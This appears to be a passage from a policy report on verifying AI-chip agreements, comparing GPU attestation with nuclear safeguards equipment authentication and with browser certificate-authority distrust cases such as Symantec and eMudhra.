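Suppose a share p of the chips has a hidden change. A random chip is unaltered with probability 1 − p, so n random chips are all unaltered with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, this has to be at most 0.05:

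n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, that gives 58.4, so the regulator has to destroy 59 chips. For p = 1%, it has to destroy 299. The table assumes the chips are GPUs at $30,000 each. The last row is an exact calculation for a site with 10,000 GPUs.

| Share of altered chips | Sample if imaging always finds the change | Sample if imaging finds it 80% of the time | Cost of the smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
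| 5% | 59 | 74 | $1.8 million |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | $9 million |
| 2 chips in 10,000 | 7,764 | About 9,700 | $233 million |

The formula assumes that the regulator picks the chips at random from a shipment much larger than the sample. The regulator should choose them after delivery, from the stock that the operator will install. Otherwise the maker could steer the choice, or learn which crate the inspectors would open and fill it with good chips.

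Destructive sampling works best against a change to the masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print circuits, because every chip printed with an altered mask has the change. A handful of samples is then enough, if imaging can detect the change. Sampling is nearly useless against an attacker who alters only two chips by hand.

The size of a chip's circuits affects how much imaging can find. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy published a test in which they photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with layout files containing 40 deliberate differences. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the chip made with the newest process, 28 nanometers. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough for people to check.

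The H100 is made with a process that produces far smaller features. A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported in 2024 that it had used X-rays to resolve details of about 4 nanometers in a modern commercial processor. But the sample was a few thousandths of a millimeter wide, and the H100's silicon covers 814 square millimeters. This suggests that inspectors could examine suspicious spots in a GPU, but imaging a whole one in such detail would be a research project.

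Some changes to a chip hardly show in ordinary images. In 2013, researchers showed that an attacker could weaken a random number generator by altering only the dopants, the impurities that make a transistor work. Another group later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but inspectors would have to know to look for them.

Inspectors also need the factory's layout files. OpenTitan publishes its chip's logic, but the factory turns that logic into a layout using cell designs that it usually keeps confidential, so the regulator would have to negotiate access.

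All this favors putting the root of trust in a small separate chip made with an older process. If each chip cost $10, destroying 299 of them would cost about $3,000, and each one could be imaged in full with a microscope. The separate chip would still need some way to get information about what the GPU was doing.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. Each accelerator or group of accelerators would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the accelerator would pass through this processor, whose design would be open source.

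The guarantee processor therefore wouldn't rely entirely on data reported by the accelerator. It could monitor which firmware enters the accelerator and, in principle, block a hidden command from outside. It could also combine records from many devices into a claim such as "this model used less than a given amount of computing" without revealing the details. But it would have access to only some of the accelerator's internal state, so it might not detect a false measurement from a circuit deep inside the GPU.

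If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs attestations. The enclosure could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy accelerators in B's data center.

The states would have to trust the design, and Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to establish that trust. The states could review an existing design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and require a justification for each choice in it. They could design a new one together. Or each of two rival blocs could make its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A third country could rely on that device as long as the blocs weren't colluding.

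Experts can check the logic of a processor and its firmware after the fact, partly with mathematical proofs. Physical defenses are much harder to check this way, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states design the enclosure jointly. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to build them well. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

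Either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a different result, so the paired processors give each bloc a veto, just as requiring approval from two rival verifiers would. For the example firmware rule, the GPU should keep running after a mismatch until inspectors have examined it.

Cost is a smaller objection. In Aarne and Petrie's example, security hardware adds 5% to the price of a chip, so duplicating it would add 10%. For the operator's 10,000 GPUs, the security hardware would then cost $30 million instead of $15 million. That is a lot of money for a rule about firmware, but perhaps not for a treaty that two military powers depend on.

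### How long it would take

Estimates of the difficulty vary with the version. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. It also warned that most of the verification methods it covered needed years of research. Fitting the device to every GPU in B and persuading both governments that it works would take longer than the two years estimated for design and testing.

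The main doubt is whether any enclosure can resist a state that has the device in its own building for years. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges, along with privacy, cost and the variety of chips and networks in use. Some of the same people worked on the FlexHEG proposal, so some of its supporters share this doubt.

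The enclosures also pose ordinary engineering problems. An H100 can give off 700 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release without creating an opening for an attacker. Technicians couldn't open the enclosure for repairs. The sensors will also raise false alarms. If 0.1% of the enclosures erased their keys by accident each year, about ten of the 10,000 GPUs would lose the ability to attest. If the enclosures also destroyed the GPUs, the operator would lose about $300,000 a year and would want to know who would cover the loss.

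Firmware updates would also make the site dependent on whoever signs them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it received new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. This would keep security fixes current, but the signer could halt the site by withholding updates. A quorum of states could sign them instead, and the agreement could let the last approved version keep running whenever the signers fail to agree.

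A regulator that only needs to enforce the firmware rule could start with tamper detection that doesn't destroy anything. If the enclosure recorded an attempt to open it and stopped signing, inspectors could visit, examine the GPU and issue a new key. An accidental alarm would lead to a visit but wouldn't destroy the GPU. Even if a skilled state could eventually defeat the enclosure, it would still be useful as long as the state couldn't open and close it again between two unannounced inspections.

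## How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment they did not supply

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors have used seals and unannounced visits for decades. They often have to take readings from instruments that a plant's operator bought, installed or shares, and still draw their own conclusions. The regulator in A has a similar problem with GPUs that NVIDIA made and the operator in B controls.

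IAEA inspectors first visited a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to recover plutonium and uranium, at West Valley, New York, in 1969. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings. At a later plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, they copied readings for 25 tanks from paper charts. Nobody had authenticated the charts, but a dishonest operator would have had to falsify several of them consistently. Modern plants collect such readings on computers, where one altered program might keep all the false readings consistent.

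### What the IAEA requires before it shares equipment

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines authentication measures as those that assure the agency that information "actually comes from the particular equipment and is genuine". *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) uses "authentication" for the whole process of confirming that a system reports conditions at the plant accurately and that nobody can manipulate it. A regulator needs this broader meaning because, if an operator puts shielding in front of a radiation detector, the detector can sign a genuine reading that is far too low.

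Sharing an instrument can save money and space and reduce staff exposure to radiation. The IAEA's agreements with states also oblige it to make full use of each state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. But a partner who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its data immediately, can cheat more easily. Authentication may also cost more than a separate instrument.

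The IAEA's policy on joint use took effect in April 2006. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, describe the main conditions:

- The IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement.
- Experts must look for weaknesses in the equipment as the partners will actually use it, in addition to the review that the IAEA requires for any instrument.
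- The equipment stays under seal, and the partner can open it only when the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every software update.
- The partner may receive data late or never. In particular, the operator should declare its own figure before it sees the IAEA's measurement. Otherwise it could adjust the declaration to hide a loss within the measurement error.

A GPU in B meets neither the sealing condition nor the update condition. The operator can open the server at any time, and it installs NVIDIA-signed firmware without asking the regulator.

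The IAEA's reviewers assume that the operator may cheat with its government's help. Tolk and Zendel describe an adversary that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practice on, and can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages. The operator in B would have 10,000 GPUs to practice on.

Partners often ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and that only the IAEA's director general could authorize such trust.

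### Checking a single gauge

If a plant operator owns the gauge that measures how much plutonium solution is in a tank, the IAEA starts by examining the design. Its own experts or an outside team look for ways to defeat the gauge, and inspectors compare the tank and pipes with the plant's drawings. Inspectors may have to do this during construction, because radiation will later keep people out.

The IAEA also has to keep custody of any part that the gauge's security depends on. If someone compromises one, the IAEA can no longer use the data for its conclusions. The equipment needs a sealed enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it. Tolk and colleagues warn that a locked cabinet isn't normally enough, even in storage or during shipment.

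Electronics close to the sensor then sign each reading with a key that the operator can't obtain. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes adding a counter or time value, which serves the same purpose as a nonce. The signed data can travel through unprotected cables, and in at least one installation it crosses the host country's network and stays on the host's computers.

The cable between the sensor and the signing electronics still needs protection. Tolk and colleagues describe a system whose designers put the electronics far from the sensors and left the cables exposed. After someone noticed the flaw, the plant needed several hundred meters of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes, all of which inspectors then had to check regularly. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have made much of the conduit unnecessary.

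A signature can't show that a gauge is accurate, so inspectors also check its readings in other ways. They can compare them with those of a portable pressure gauge, or test a radiation detector by placing a sealed radioactive source of known strength in front of it. If the IAEA keeps spare modules on site, inspectors can replace a randomly chosen module with a spare and examine the one they removed. They can also take a sample from the tank at short notice and send it to an independent laboratory, or compare readings between tanks, since solution that leaves one should arrive in the next.

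### The Rokkasho reprocessing plant

The largest test of shared equipment has been at Rokkasho in northern Japan, a plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Between 1988 and 1992, experts from five countries, the European Communities and the IAEA discussed how to inspect it. They preferred independent instruments but accepted that limited money and space might force the IAEA to use the operator's.

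The plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Ehinger and Johnson describe several forms of sharing:

| Equipment | Users | How inspectors authenticate it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauges on the 12 most important tanks | IAEA and Japan | Separate high-accuracy gauges with authenticated data | The gauges depend on air tubes built into the tanks |
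| Gauges on 80 other tanks | IAEA, Japan and the operator | Inspectors receive a copy of the signal, and software compares the tanks | The signal starts in the operator's gauge |
| Sampling system | IAEA, Japan and the operator | Inspectors use their own vials and track them through the tubes | It can't sample many tanks at once |
| On-site laboratory | IAEA and Japan | Inspectors control the samples, instruments and software | Each party must still reach its own result |

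The sampling system shows how inspectors can authenticate a machine they don't own. It sends small containers through air-driven tubes at 20 meters per second. The inspectors load their own empty containers, and their own detectors record when each one passes. An unexpected delay could reveal that someone diverted a container on its way to the laboratory.

Most of Rokkasho's systems had few or no authentication features at first, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. In one case, the inspectors had planned to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums but couldn't justify the cost of authenticating it, so they check a random selection of drums with a separate gamma-ray detector.

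The inspections also exposed an honest mistake. Metal sheaths around the measuring tubes in an important tank trapped air bubbles and caused false pressure readings. Japan had built an exact copy of the tank for testing beforehand, but the operator still had to cut the sheaths away at great expense. A review of GPUs is also likely to find more mistakes than sabotage.

Inspectors still have to plan samples well in advance, which makes surprise checks harder. They also need a substitute for the on-site laboratory if it has to close. The IAEA and Japan have run that laboratory together since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes a plan to use the operator's own laboratory instead, which brings back the problem of authenticating samples and procedures.

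Even accurate, authenticated measurements couldn't detect every important loss. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant would handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The IAEA therefore added short-notice visits, cameras and checks of operating records.

Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent equipment wherever possible. They suggest this might have been cheaper at Rokkasho, but accept that a crowded plant will always need some sharing. The IAEA still plans extensive joint use of equipment at J-MOX, a fuel plant under construction on the same site, according to Chew, Emmer and colleagues.

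Rokkasho is better evidence about the cost of authentication than about how well it works over decades. Safeguards began there in March 2006, but *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019) still described the plant as not yet operational. Suzuki wrote in *Rokkasho Redux* that it was more than 25 years behind schedule.

### When the host has secrets to protect

Inspectors have a harder task with nuclear warheads. A state dismantling warheads may want to prove that a closed container holds plutonium from one, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the weapon's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a shielded box in which a detector and a computer analyze the radiation and show the inspectors only a green or red light.

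The host state has to certify that the box can't leak secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter. The inspectors have to authenticate the box, which includes checking that no hidden switch can turn the light green. The two tasks conflict. Inspectors could authenticate the box most easily by studying its raw data and taking it home afterward, but the host can't allow either. A box that the host built alone would be the easiest for it to certify, but inspectors would have the most reason to doubt it.

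The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to let the IAEA check plutonium from weapons without learning secrets. Their equipment would test a few agreed properties, such as whether a container held more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Russian scientists later built a prototype with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. It had an open mode, which displayed full data from an unclassified source, and a secure mode, which showed only lights indicating the test results. Inspectors could therefore test the detector on a known source first, though they would still have to rule out a program that behaved differently in secure mode. The three parties never brought a verification agreement into force, so the approach has no record in routine inspections.

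The UK and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the UK couldn't share weapons secrets with it, so the engineers needed a design that both could study in full. In early trials they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and the UK playing the inspectors.

Joint design helped both sides, because each could examine every part and object to any that seemed unnecessary. A good design doesn't guarantee that a particular box follows it, but random selection can help check. If the host builds ten boxes, the inspectors can choose five at random to take home and dismantle, then choose one of the others to use on the warhead. If the host has altered one box, the inspectors have a 50% chance of dismantling it and only a 10% chance of using it on the warhead. If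 the inspectors supply the boxes instead, the host can choose some to dismantle.

The inspectors have to do this before the measurement. Afterward, the host will normally keep the box in case it contains secret data.

### Which methods suit accelerators

An article published by the Acronym Institute warned of a "disturbing tendency" to consider equipment built for domestic nuclear security for use in treaty monitoring without enough scrutiny. NVIDIA likewise built its attestation for a different purpose, to serve cloud customers, so a regulator should decide which of the nuclear inspectors' authentication methods it needs to add.

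**The regulator's own signing key** is a practice that transfers well to GPUs. The regulator could install a small module with its own key in each server. The module would send a nonce to each GPU through the server's wiring, time the response and sign the result. Sealing the wiring would make it much harder for the operator to pass the nonce to a GPU in another country. At an assumed $500 each, modules for 1,250 servers would cost $625,000, or about 0.2% of the price of the GPUs.

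The module would have the same weakness as the inspectors' copies of the tank signals at Rokkasho. If a GPU reports a false firmware hash, the module will copy and sign it. The regulator's key is therefore more useful in an instrument that takes its own measurement, such as a power meter.

The operator might suspect the module of copying its AI models. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may cover even military and intelligence uses of AI, where the host's fears could be as strong as they are about warheads. A and B could design the module together and order 1,300 of them, 50 more than they need. Each side would then choose 25 at random to dismantle. If the supplier had altered 10% of the modules, each side would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If it had altered only two, the chance would be less than 4%.

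**Random re-tests** also transfer well, because the operator can easily spare a few GPUs for a day. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a violation, and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would matter. For nuclear material, D depends on how many containers a state would have to falsify to divert enough material to cause concern. A regulator has to choose its own threshold for GPUs.

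Suppose it wants a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered GPU, so β is 0.1. If it is concerned only about 760 or more altered GPUs, roughly the computing power at which the US remote-access rule applies, it needs to test 31 GPUs. That number rises to 228 if 100 altered GPUs would matter, and to 6,838 if two would matter, at which point random testing is no longer practical.

Inspectors could move the selected GPUs to a test server that the regulator supplied, in an on-site room similar to the laboratory at Rokkasho. Re-testing them there still wouldn't expose a false hash in NVIDIA's manifest.

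Inspectors can't give each GPU the close attention that each instrument gets at Rokkasho, because the site has 10,000 GPUs and Rokkasho has only a few hundred signals. The regulator could instead review each GPU model once and seal racks rather than individual GPUs. With four servers to a rack, inspectors would have 313 racks to check, which would take about 26 hours at five minutes each.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from **slow change** in the equipment they authenticate, an advantage the AI regulator lacks. A pressure gauge can stay in place for many years, while GPUs receive several software updates a year and operators replace them with new models. The regulator could put more of its effort into modules and meters outside the GPU, which needn't change each time NVIDIA updates its firmware.

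Nuclear inspectors get **access** through treaties. States with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear plant, according to the IAEA's guidance for designers of reprocessing plants. The regulator in A has no comparable right of access in B or to NVIDIA's design files in C. Without a treaty, A could require inspections of any operator that sells AI services to customers in A. Operators could also make a design review a condition of buying the chips.

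These terms need to be in place before construction. Even at Rokkasho, where the IAEA saw early designs, the operator's existing contracts made changes very difficult.

**Cheap reference sources** have no close equivalent for GPUs. A sealed radioactive source emits a predictable amount of radiation whatever its maker claims, but the correct hash for NVIDIA's firmware comes from NVIDIA. To test the verifier, the regulator could keep a few deliberately altered GPUs that should fail, such as one with debugging enabled. Each would cost about $30,000, and the regulator would probably need NVIDIA's help.

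For some rules, a standard computation is a better substitute. The regulator could run it on a GPU it trusts, record the time and power it takes, and use the results to check the meters in B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more ambitious version, in which secured computers check samples of the declared work and sensors test whether the declared work adds up to the site's total computing. It suggests that operators could add the sensors to existing chips, though the method probably needs separate trusted computers. For the firmware rule in the example, either version would provide supporting evidence at best, since power readings can't show whether debugging is closed.

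## How browsers withdraw trust from certificate authorities

The regulator in A needs a way to stop accepting NVIDIA's certificates if NVIDIA signs false ones or loses control of its keys. Browser makers have faced the same problem with certificate authorities, the organizations that certify websites. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser follows the site's certificate chain to a trust anchor in its root store. A dishonest authority could certify a thief's website as the bank's, much as a dishonest chipmaker could certify a GPU that doesn't exist.

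Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each decide, through a root program, which certificate authorities their products accept. *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a guide from the hosting company ITLDC, explains that an authority can normally certify almost any domain. One bad authority therefore endangers almost any website, including those that have never dealt with it.

### From sudden removal to cut-off dates

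In 2011, attackers broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and made false certificates for Google, Yahoo and other companies. Investigators later identified 531, according to ITLDC, but poor logging left the total uncertain. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran reported that Google's Chrome browser had warned him about a false certificate. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. Dutch government websites also used its certificates, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request.

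In March 2015, Google discovered false certificates for its own domains. CNNIC, the Chinese state body that manages the country's domain names, had given an Egyptian company an intermediate certificate that could certify any website. Google (2015) saw no sign of abuse but concluded that CNNIC had delegated its power to "an organization that was not fit to hold it". On April 1 it decided to drop CNNIC's roots, though it temporarily accepted a list of existing certificates. Mozilla refused only certificates dated April 1 or later, so websites with earlier certificates were not affected.

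A certificate authority can easily evade a cut-off date by backdating certificates. WoSign, a Chinese authority, did this to keep issuing certificates with an outdated hash function after browser makers stopped accepting new ones in January 2016. Mozilla uncovered the backdating that year, along with WoSign's secret purchase of another authority, StartCom. WoSign denied both until the evidence was overwhelming, according to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*. Mozilla and Google refused certificates from either company dated after October 21, 2016. Google then gradually shortened its list of older certificates that still worked, and stopped trusting both companies entirely in 2017.

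Symantec was much harder to remove, because by Google's count it had issued more than 30% of valid website certificates in 2015. In January 2017, researcher Andrew Ayer found improperly issued Symantec certificates in public logs. Google investigated and said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who issued certificates on its behalf, although Symantec disputed the scale of the problem. Google withdrew trust in stages. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Google began requiring the company to log them all. In October 2018, Chrome stopped accepting the rest of the certificates from Symantec's old systems. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which could supply replacements.

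Browser makers have also withdrawn trust without finding a false certificate. In November 2022, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and others showed that the authority TrustCor shared corporate officers with a company that had distributed spyware. gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers* (2022) reports that Mozilla decided to distrust certificates TrustCor issued after November 30, and threatened to remove TrustCor's roots sooner if TrustCor backdated certificates.

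Chrome withdrew its trust from Entrust in 2024 because smaller failures had accumulated. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* described Entrust's new promises as too similar to those it had already broken. Google announced the decision in June and set a cut-off of November 11, which gave customers more than four months to find another authority.

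Google made a similar decision in 2025 about Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of July 31. According to Bug.hr's *Google odbacuje traljave certifikatore*, Netlock had left an intermediate certificate out of a shared public database for more than a year, and Chunghwa had issued 247 certificates with badly structured names. Bug.hr attributes these failures to sloppiness, not malice. According to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025), Apple had already stopped trusting one of Netlock's roots in November 2024.

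### eMudhra's weak keys

The Indian certificate authority eMudhra generated 16 key pairs for intermediate certificates on April 30, 2025. A line in its transfer script cut eight of the private keys down to one byte, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. The keys should have been numbers more than 100 digits long, but they ranged from 4 to 237. A researcher who calls himself Wayne found them on October 17, 2026, while checking a public database of certificates, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). He proved that he had the keys by signing a short message with each one.

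Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the eight certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, by Mozilla's Dennis Jackson. Google blocked them the same day, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. Mozilla also removed the root certificate above them from its root store to protect other software that uses the store but not Firefox's blocklist.

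Another eMudhra root, G1, had no known weak keys. But Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight keys. Google set a cut-off of November 16 and kept accepting older certificates, as did Mozilla. Microsoft chose to remove eMudhra's ten remaining roots on November 16, and eMudhra said Apple would stop trusting all its certificates on November 30.

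Some customers therefore had to replace their certificates twice. By October 28, US customers with about 30,800 certificates under the removed root had switched to G1. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) infers that these customers included InCommon, a certificate service for US universities. InCommon then asked its members to replace their certificates again by November 16. A regulator should likewise hesitate to let a chipmaker replace one doubtful key with another that it created at the same time.

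### Rules, audits, reports and logs

Browser makers publish their rules in advance, so an authority can't plausibly claim that it didn't know them. Google accepts an authority only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Some withdrawals are routine. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, newer roots lose website trust 15 years after their keys are created. A regulator could set a similar end date for a chipmaker's issuing keys, provided it kept accepting GPUs already certified with them.

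Outside auditors check authorities every year, but eMudhra's weak keys passed two rounds of audits. eMudhra has admitted that its key ceremony did not test the keys' strength. Murali Rao of the accounting firm EY said in Business Today's *eMudhra’s SSL/TLS exit leaves questions over weak key lapse and security controls* that audits "must test the cryptographic keys actually published". An auditor who reads only the written procedures can miss a key that anyone could guess in under a second.

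Authorities must also report their failures in public, which lets outsiders compare what a company says over time. *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that eMudhra wrote on October 19 that its other eight keys were unaffected. On November 7 it revoked those too, because it couldn't establish that it had handled them according to its own rules. But people also have to notice what the reports mean. NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* quotes Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, who pointed out that eMudhra's revocation lists had produced invalid signatures in May 2025. The company signed them again with the same weak keys.

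Public logs can reveal a false certificate even if the authority says nothing. This system, called Certificate Transparency, works roughly as follows, according to HTTP Toolkit's *Android Chrome 99 expands Certificate Transparency, breaking all MitM dev tools*:

1. The authority sends the details of each new certificate to one or more independent logs.
2. Each log records the certificate and returns a signed timestamp. The log links its entries with hashes, so its operator can't quietly change or delete one.
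3. The authority includes the timestamps in the certificate.
4. The browser rejects certificates without timestamps from logs it trusts.

A bank can then search the logs for its own name and discover a certificate it never requested. The timestamps also solve the WoSign problem of backdated certificates. For Entrust, Chunghwa, Netlock and eMudhra, Google went by the earliest log timestamp, which the authority can't backdate on its own.

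Logs can miss misused certificates, because much software outside browsers doesn't check for timestamps. No logged certificate suggested that anyone had misused eMudhra's weak keys, but Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* cites the researchers' warning that attacks on such software might not appear in the logs.

### The dispute over Article 45

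Governments have an interest in these decisions too. CNNIC is a state body, and Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) shows that the 2025 cut-off covered certificates whose issuer field names Taiwan's cabinet. Users also reported that two Indian government websites failed to load after Mozilla removed the eMudhra root.

In 2021, the European Commission proposed changes to eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Under Article 45, browsers would have to recognize a type of certificate that confirms the legal identity of a website's owner. Member states would approve and supervise the authorities that issue these certificates.

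Supporters wanted users to see which company was behind a website. They also objected that a few American companies could decide which European certificate authorities were usable. State supervisors have legal powers to investigate a certificate authority, whereas a browser maker can mainly ask questions and threaten to remove it.

More than 500 academics opposed the draft in a November 2023 open letter. They warned that a browser would have to accept any authority that a member state approved, and couldn't hold it to stricter security rules or remove it without that state's permission. A single government could then use a cooperative authority to intercept web traffic across the EU.

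The final regulation, which came into force in May 2024, keeps the duty to recognize these certificates and forbids extra mandatory requirements for them. But Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautions against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's owner and the authority that issued it. The supervisor then investigates, and if it leaves the certificate's approved status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. A recital also preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure web traffic, so they may be able to display the owner's identity from one certificate while securing the connection with another.

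This exception is an important concession, but it suits a sudden breach better than a slow decline in an authority's conduct. Google's case against Entrust rested on years of broken promises, which would be harder to present as a concern about particular certificates. The supervisor who reviews the precautions also belongs to the state that approved the authority, and may not want to admit a mistake. A treaty on AI chips would have the same problem if it gave C the final decision on whether other states must accept NVIDIA's certificates.

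### What changes when the certificate belongs to a chip

A website's owner can usually get a certificate from another authority within days, but a GPU's endorser is fixed at manufacture. Endorsements from inspectors or server builders can't replace the chipmaker's. If the regulator insisted on a different chipmaker, the operator in B would have to replace 10,000 GPUs at a cost of about $300 million.

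There are hundreds of certificate authorities but very few makers of advanced AI accelerators. Google could easily apply its test of value against risk to Netlock because few Chrome users would miss it. Under the same test, a regulator would almost always keep NVIDIA, because without its certificates the regulator could not check most of the chips remotely. If A's verifier stopped accepting NVIDIA's root and had no other list of trusted keys, all 10,000 GPUs at the site would fail attestation every week. Inspectors would again need about four weeks to visit every server, and they could confirm that the GPUs were present but not which firmware they ran.

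The Symantec case is the closest precedent for withdrawing trust from a dominant endorser. Google took about 19 months from its first public proposal to the final removal of trust in Symantec's certificates, even though Symantec's customers could switch to a competitor.

A chipmaker might also respond by giving up attestation. Website certificates brought in about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, and the company announced its exit from that business five days after Wayne's report, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra exits SSL/TLS certificate business following cryptographic failure*. NVIDIA earns most of its money from selling chips, so it may not be hurt much if a regulator rejects its attestations. A cut-off date gives the regulator more leverage, because operators covered by the rule would have reason to stop buying new NVIDIA GPUs. The amount of leverage depends on how many operators the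 rule covers.

False certificates are also harder to notice for GPUs than for websites. A bank watches the logs for certificates issued in its own name, but a GPU that doesn't exist has no owner to do this. To find a false certificate, someone would have to compare the log with NVIDIA's production records and the server builders' lists.

Withdrawing trust would be easier for the regulator than for browser makers in one respect, because a treaty would have only a few verifiers and their operators could update all of them in a day. Old phones, smart-home devices and other neglected software may go on trusting eMudhra's weak keys for years. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) reports a warning from the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda that the clean-up could be harder than for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software.

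### A distrust procedure for the 10,000 GPUs

A regulator could adapt the browser makers' methods in six steps. The deadlines are suggestions.

1. **Open an issuance log before anything goes wrong.** NVIDIA would send every device certificate to two logs in different states within a day of signing it. Each log would return a signed timestamp. An entry needs the GPU's certificate and model but not its buyer. At 2 kilobytes each, ten million entries would take up 20 gigabytes. Outside researchers could test the public keys for weaknesses, as Wayne did. NVIDIA would probably object that competitors could count its production, so the logs could give inspectors the entries at once and publish them three months later.

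2. **Block a stolen key as soon as someone proves the theft.** If anyone produces a message signed with a plant's issuing key, as Wayne did with eMudhra's keys, every verifier should stop accepting unenrolled GPUs certified with that key within a day. This shouldn't need a vote, because anyone can check the signature. C could abuse the rule by ordering NVIDIA to sign such a message, so the block should lead to inspections and not to penalties for the operator.

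3. **Set a cut-off date by log timestamp.** For repeated failures, such as missing reports, the regulator should announce the date 90 days ahead. After a theft, the cut-off has to be the earliest day on which the thief could have had the key, which may be long before anyone noticed. eMudhra's keys had been weak for more than 17 months.

4. **Sort the operator's GPUs by when they entered the log and the registry.** Suppose a thief copies the issuing key that certified every GPU at the site:

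| GPUs in B | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled before the cut-off | 8,640 | Weekly attestation continues |
| Logged before the cut-off but not yet enrolled | 960 | Inspectors enroll them within 30 days |
| Logged after the cut-off | 400 | Inspectors open the servers and compare the keys with the builder's list before enrolling any |
| Missing from the log | None expected | Suspend them, examine the hardware and question NVIDIA |

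The 960 GPUs are in 120 servers, which three teams of inspectors could enroll in about two days. The other 400 GPUs are in 50 servers and would take longer because of the extra checks. All the GPUs could keep running in the meantime. The operator shouldn't face a penalty for NVIDIA's lost key.

If the failure were in NVIDIA's key generator, the regulator would also have to test the 8,640 enrolled keys and suspend any weak ones.

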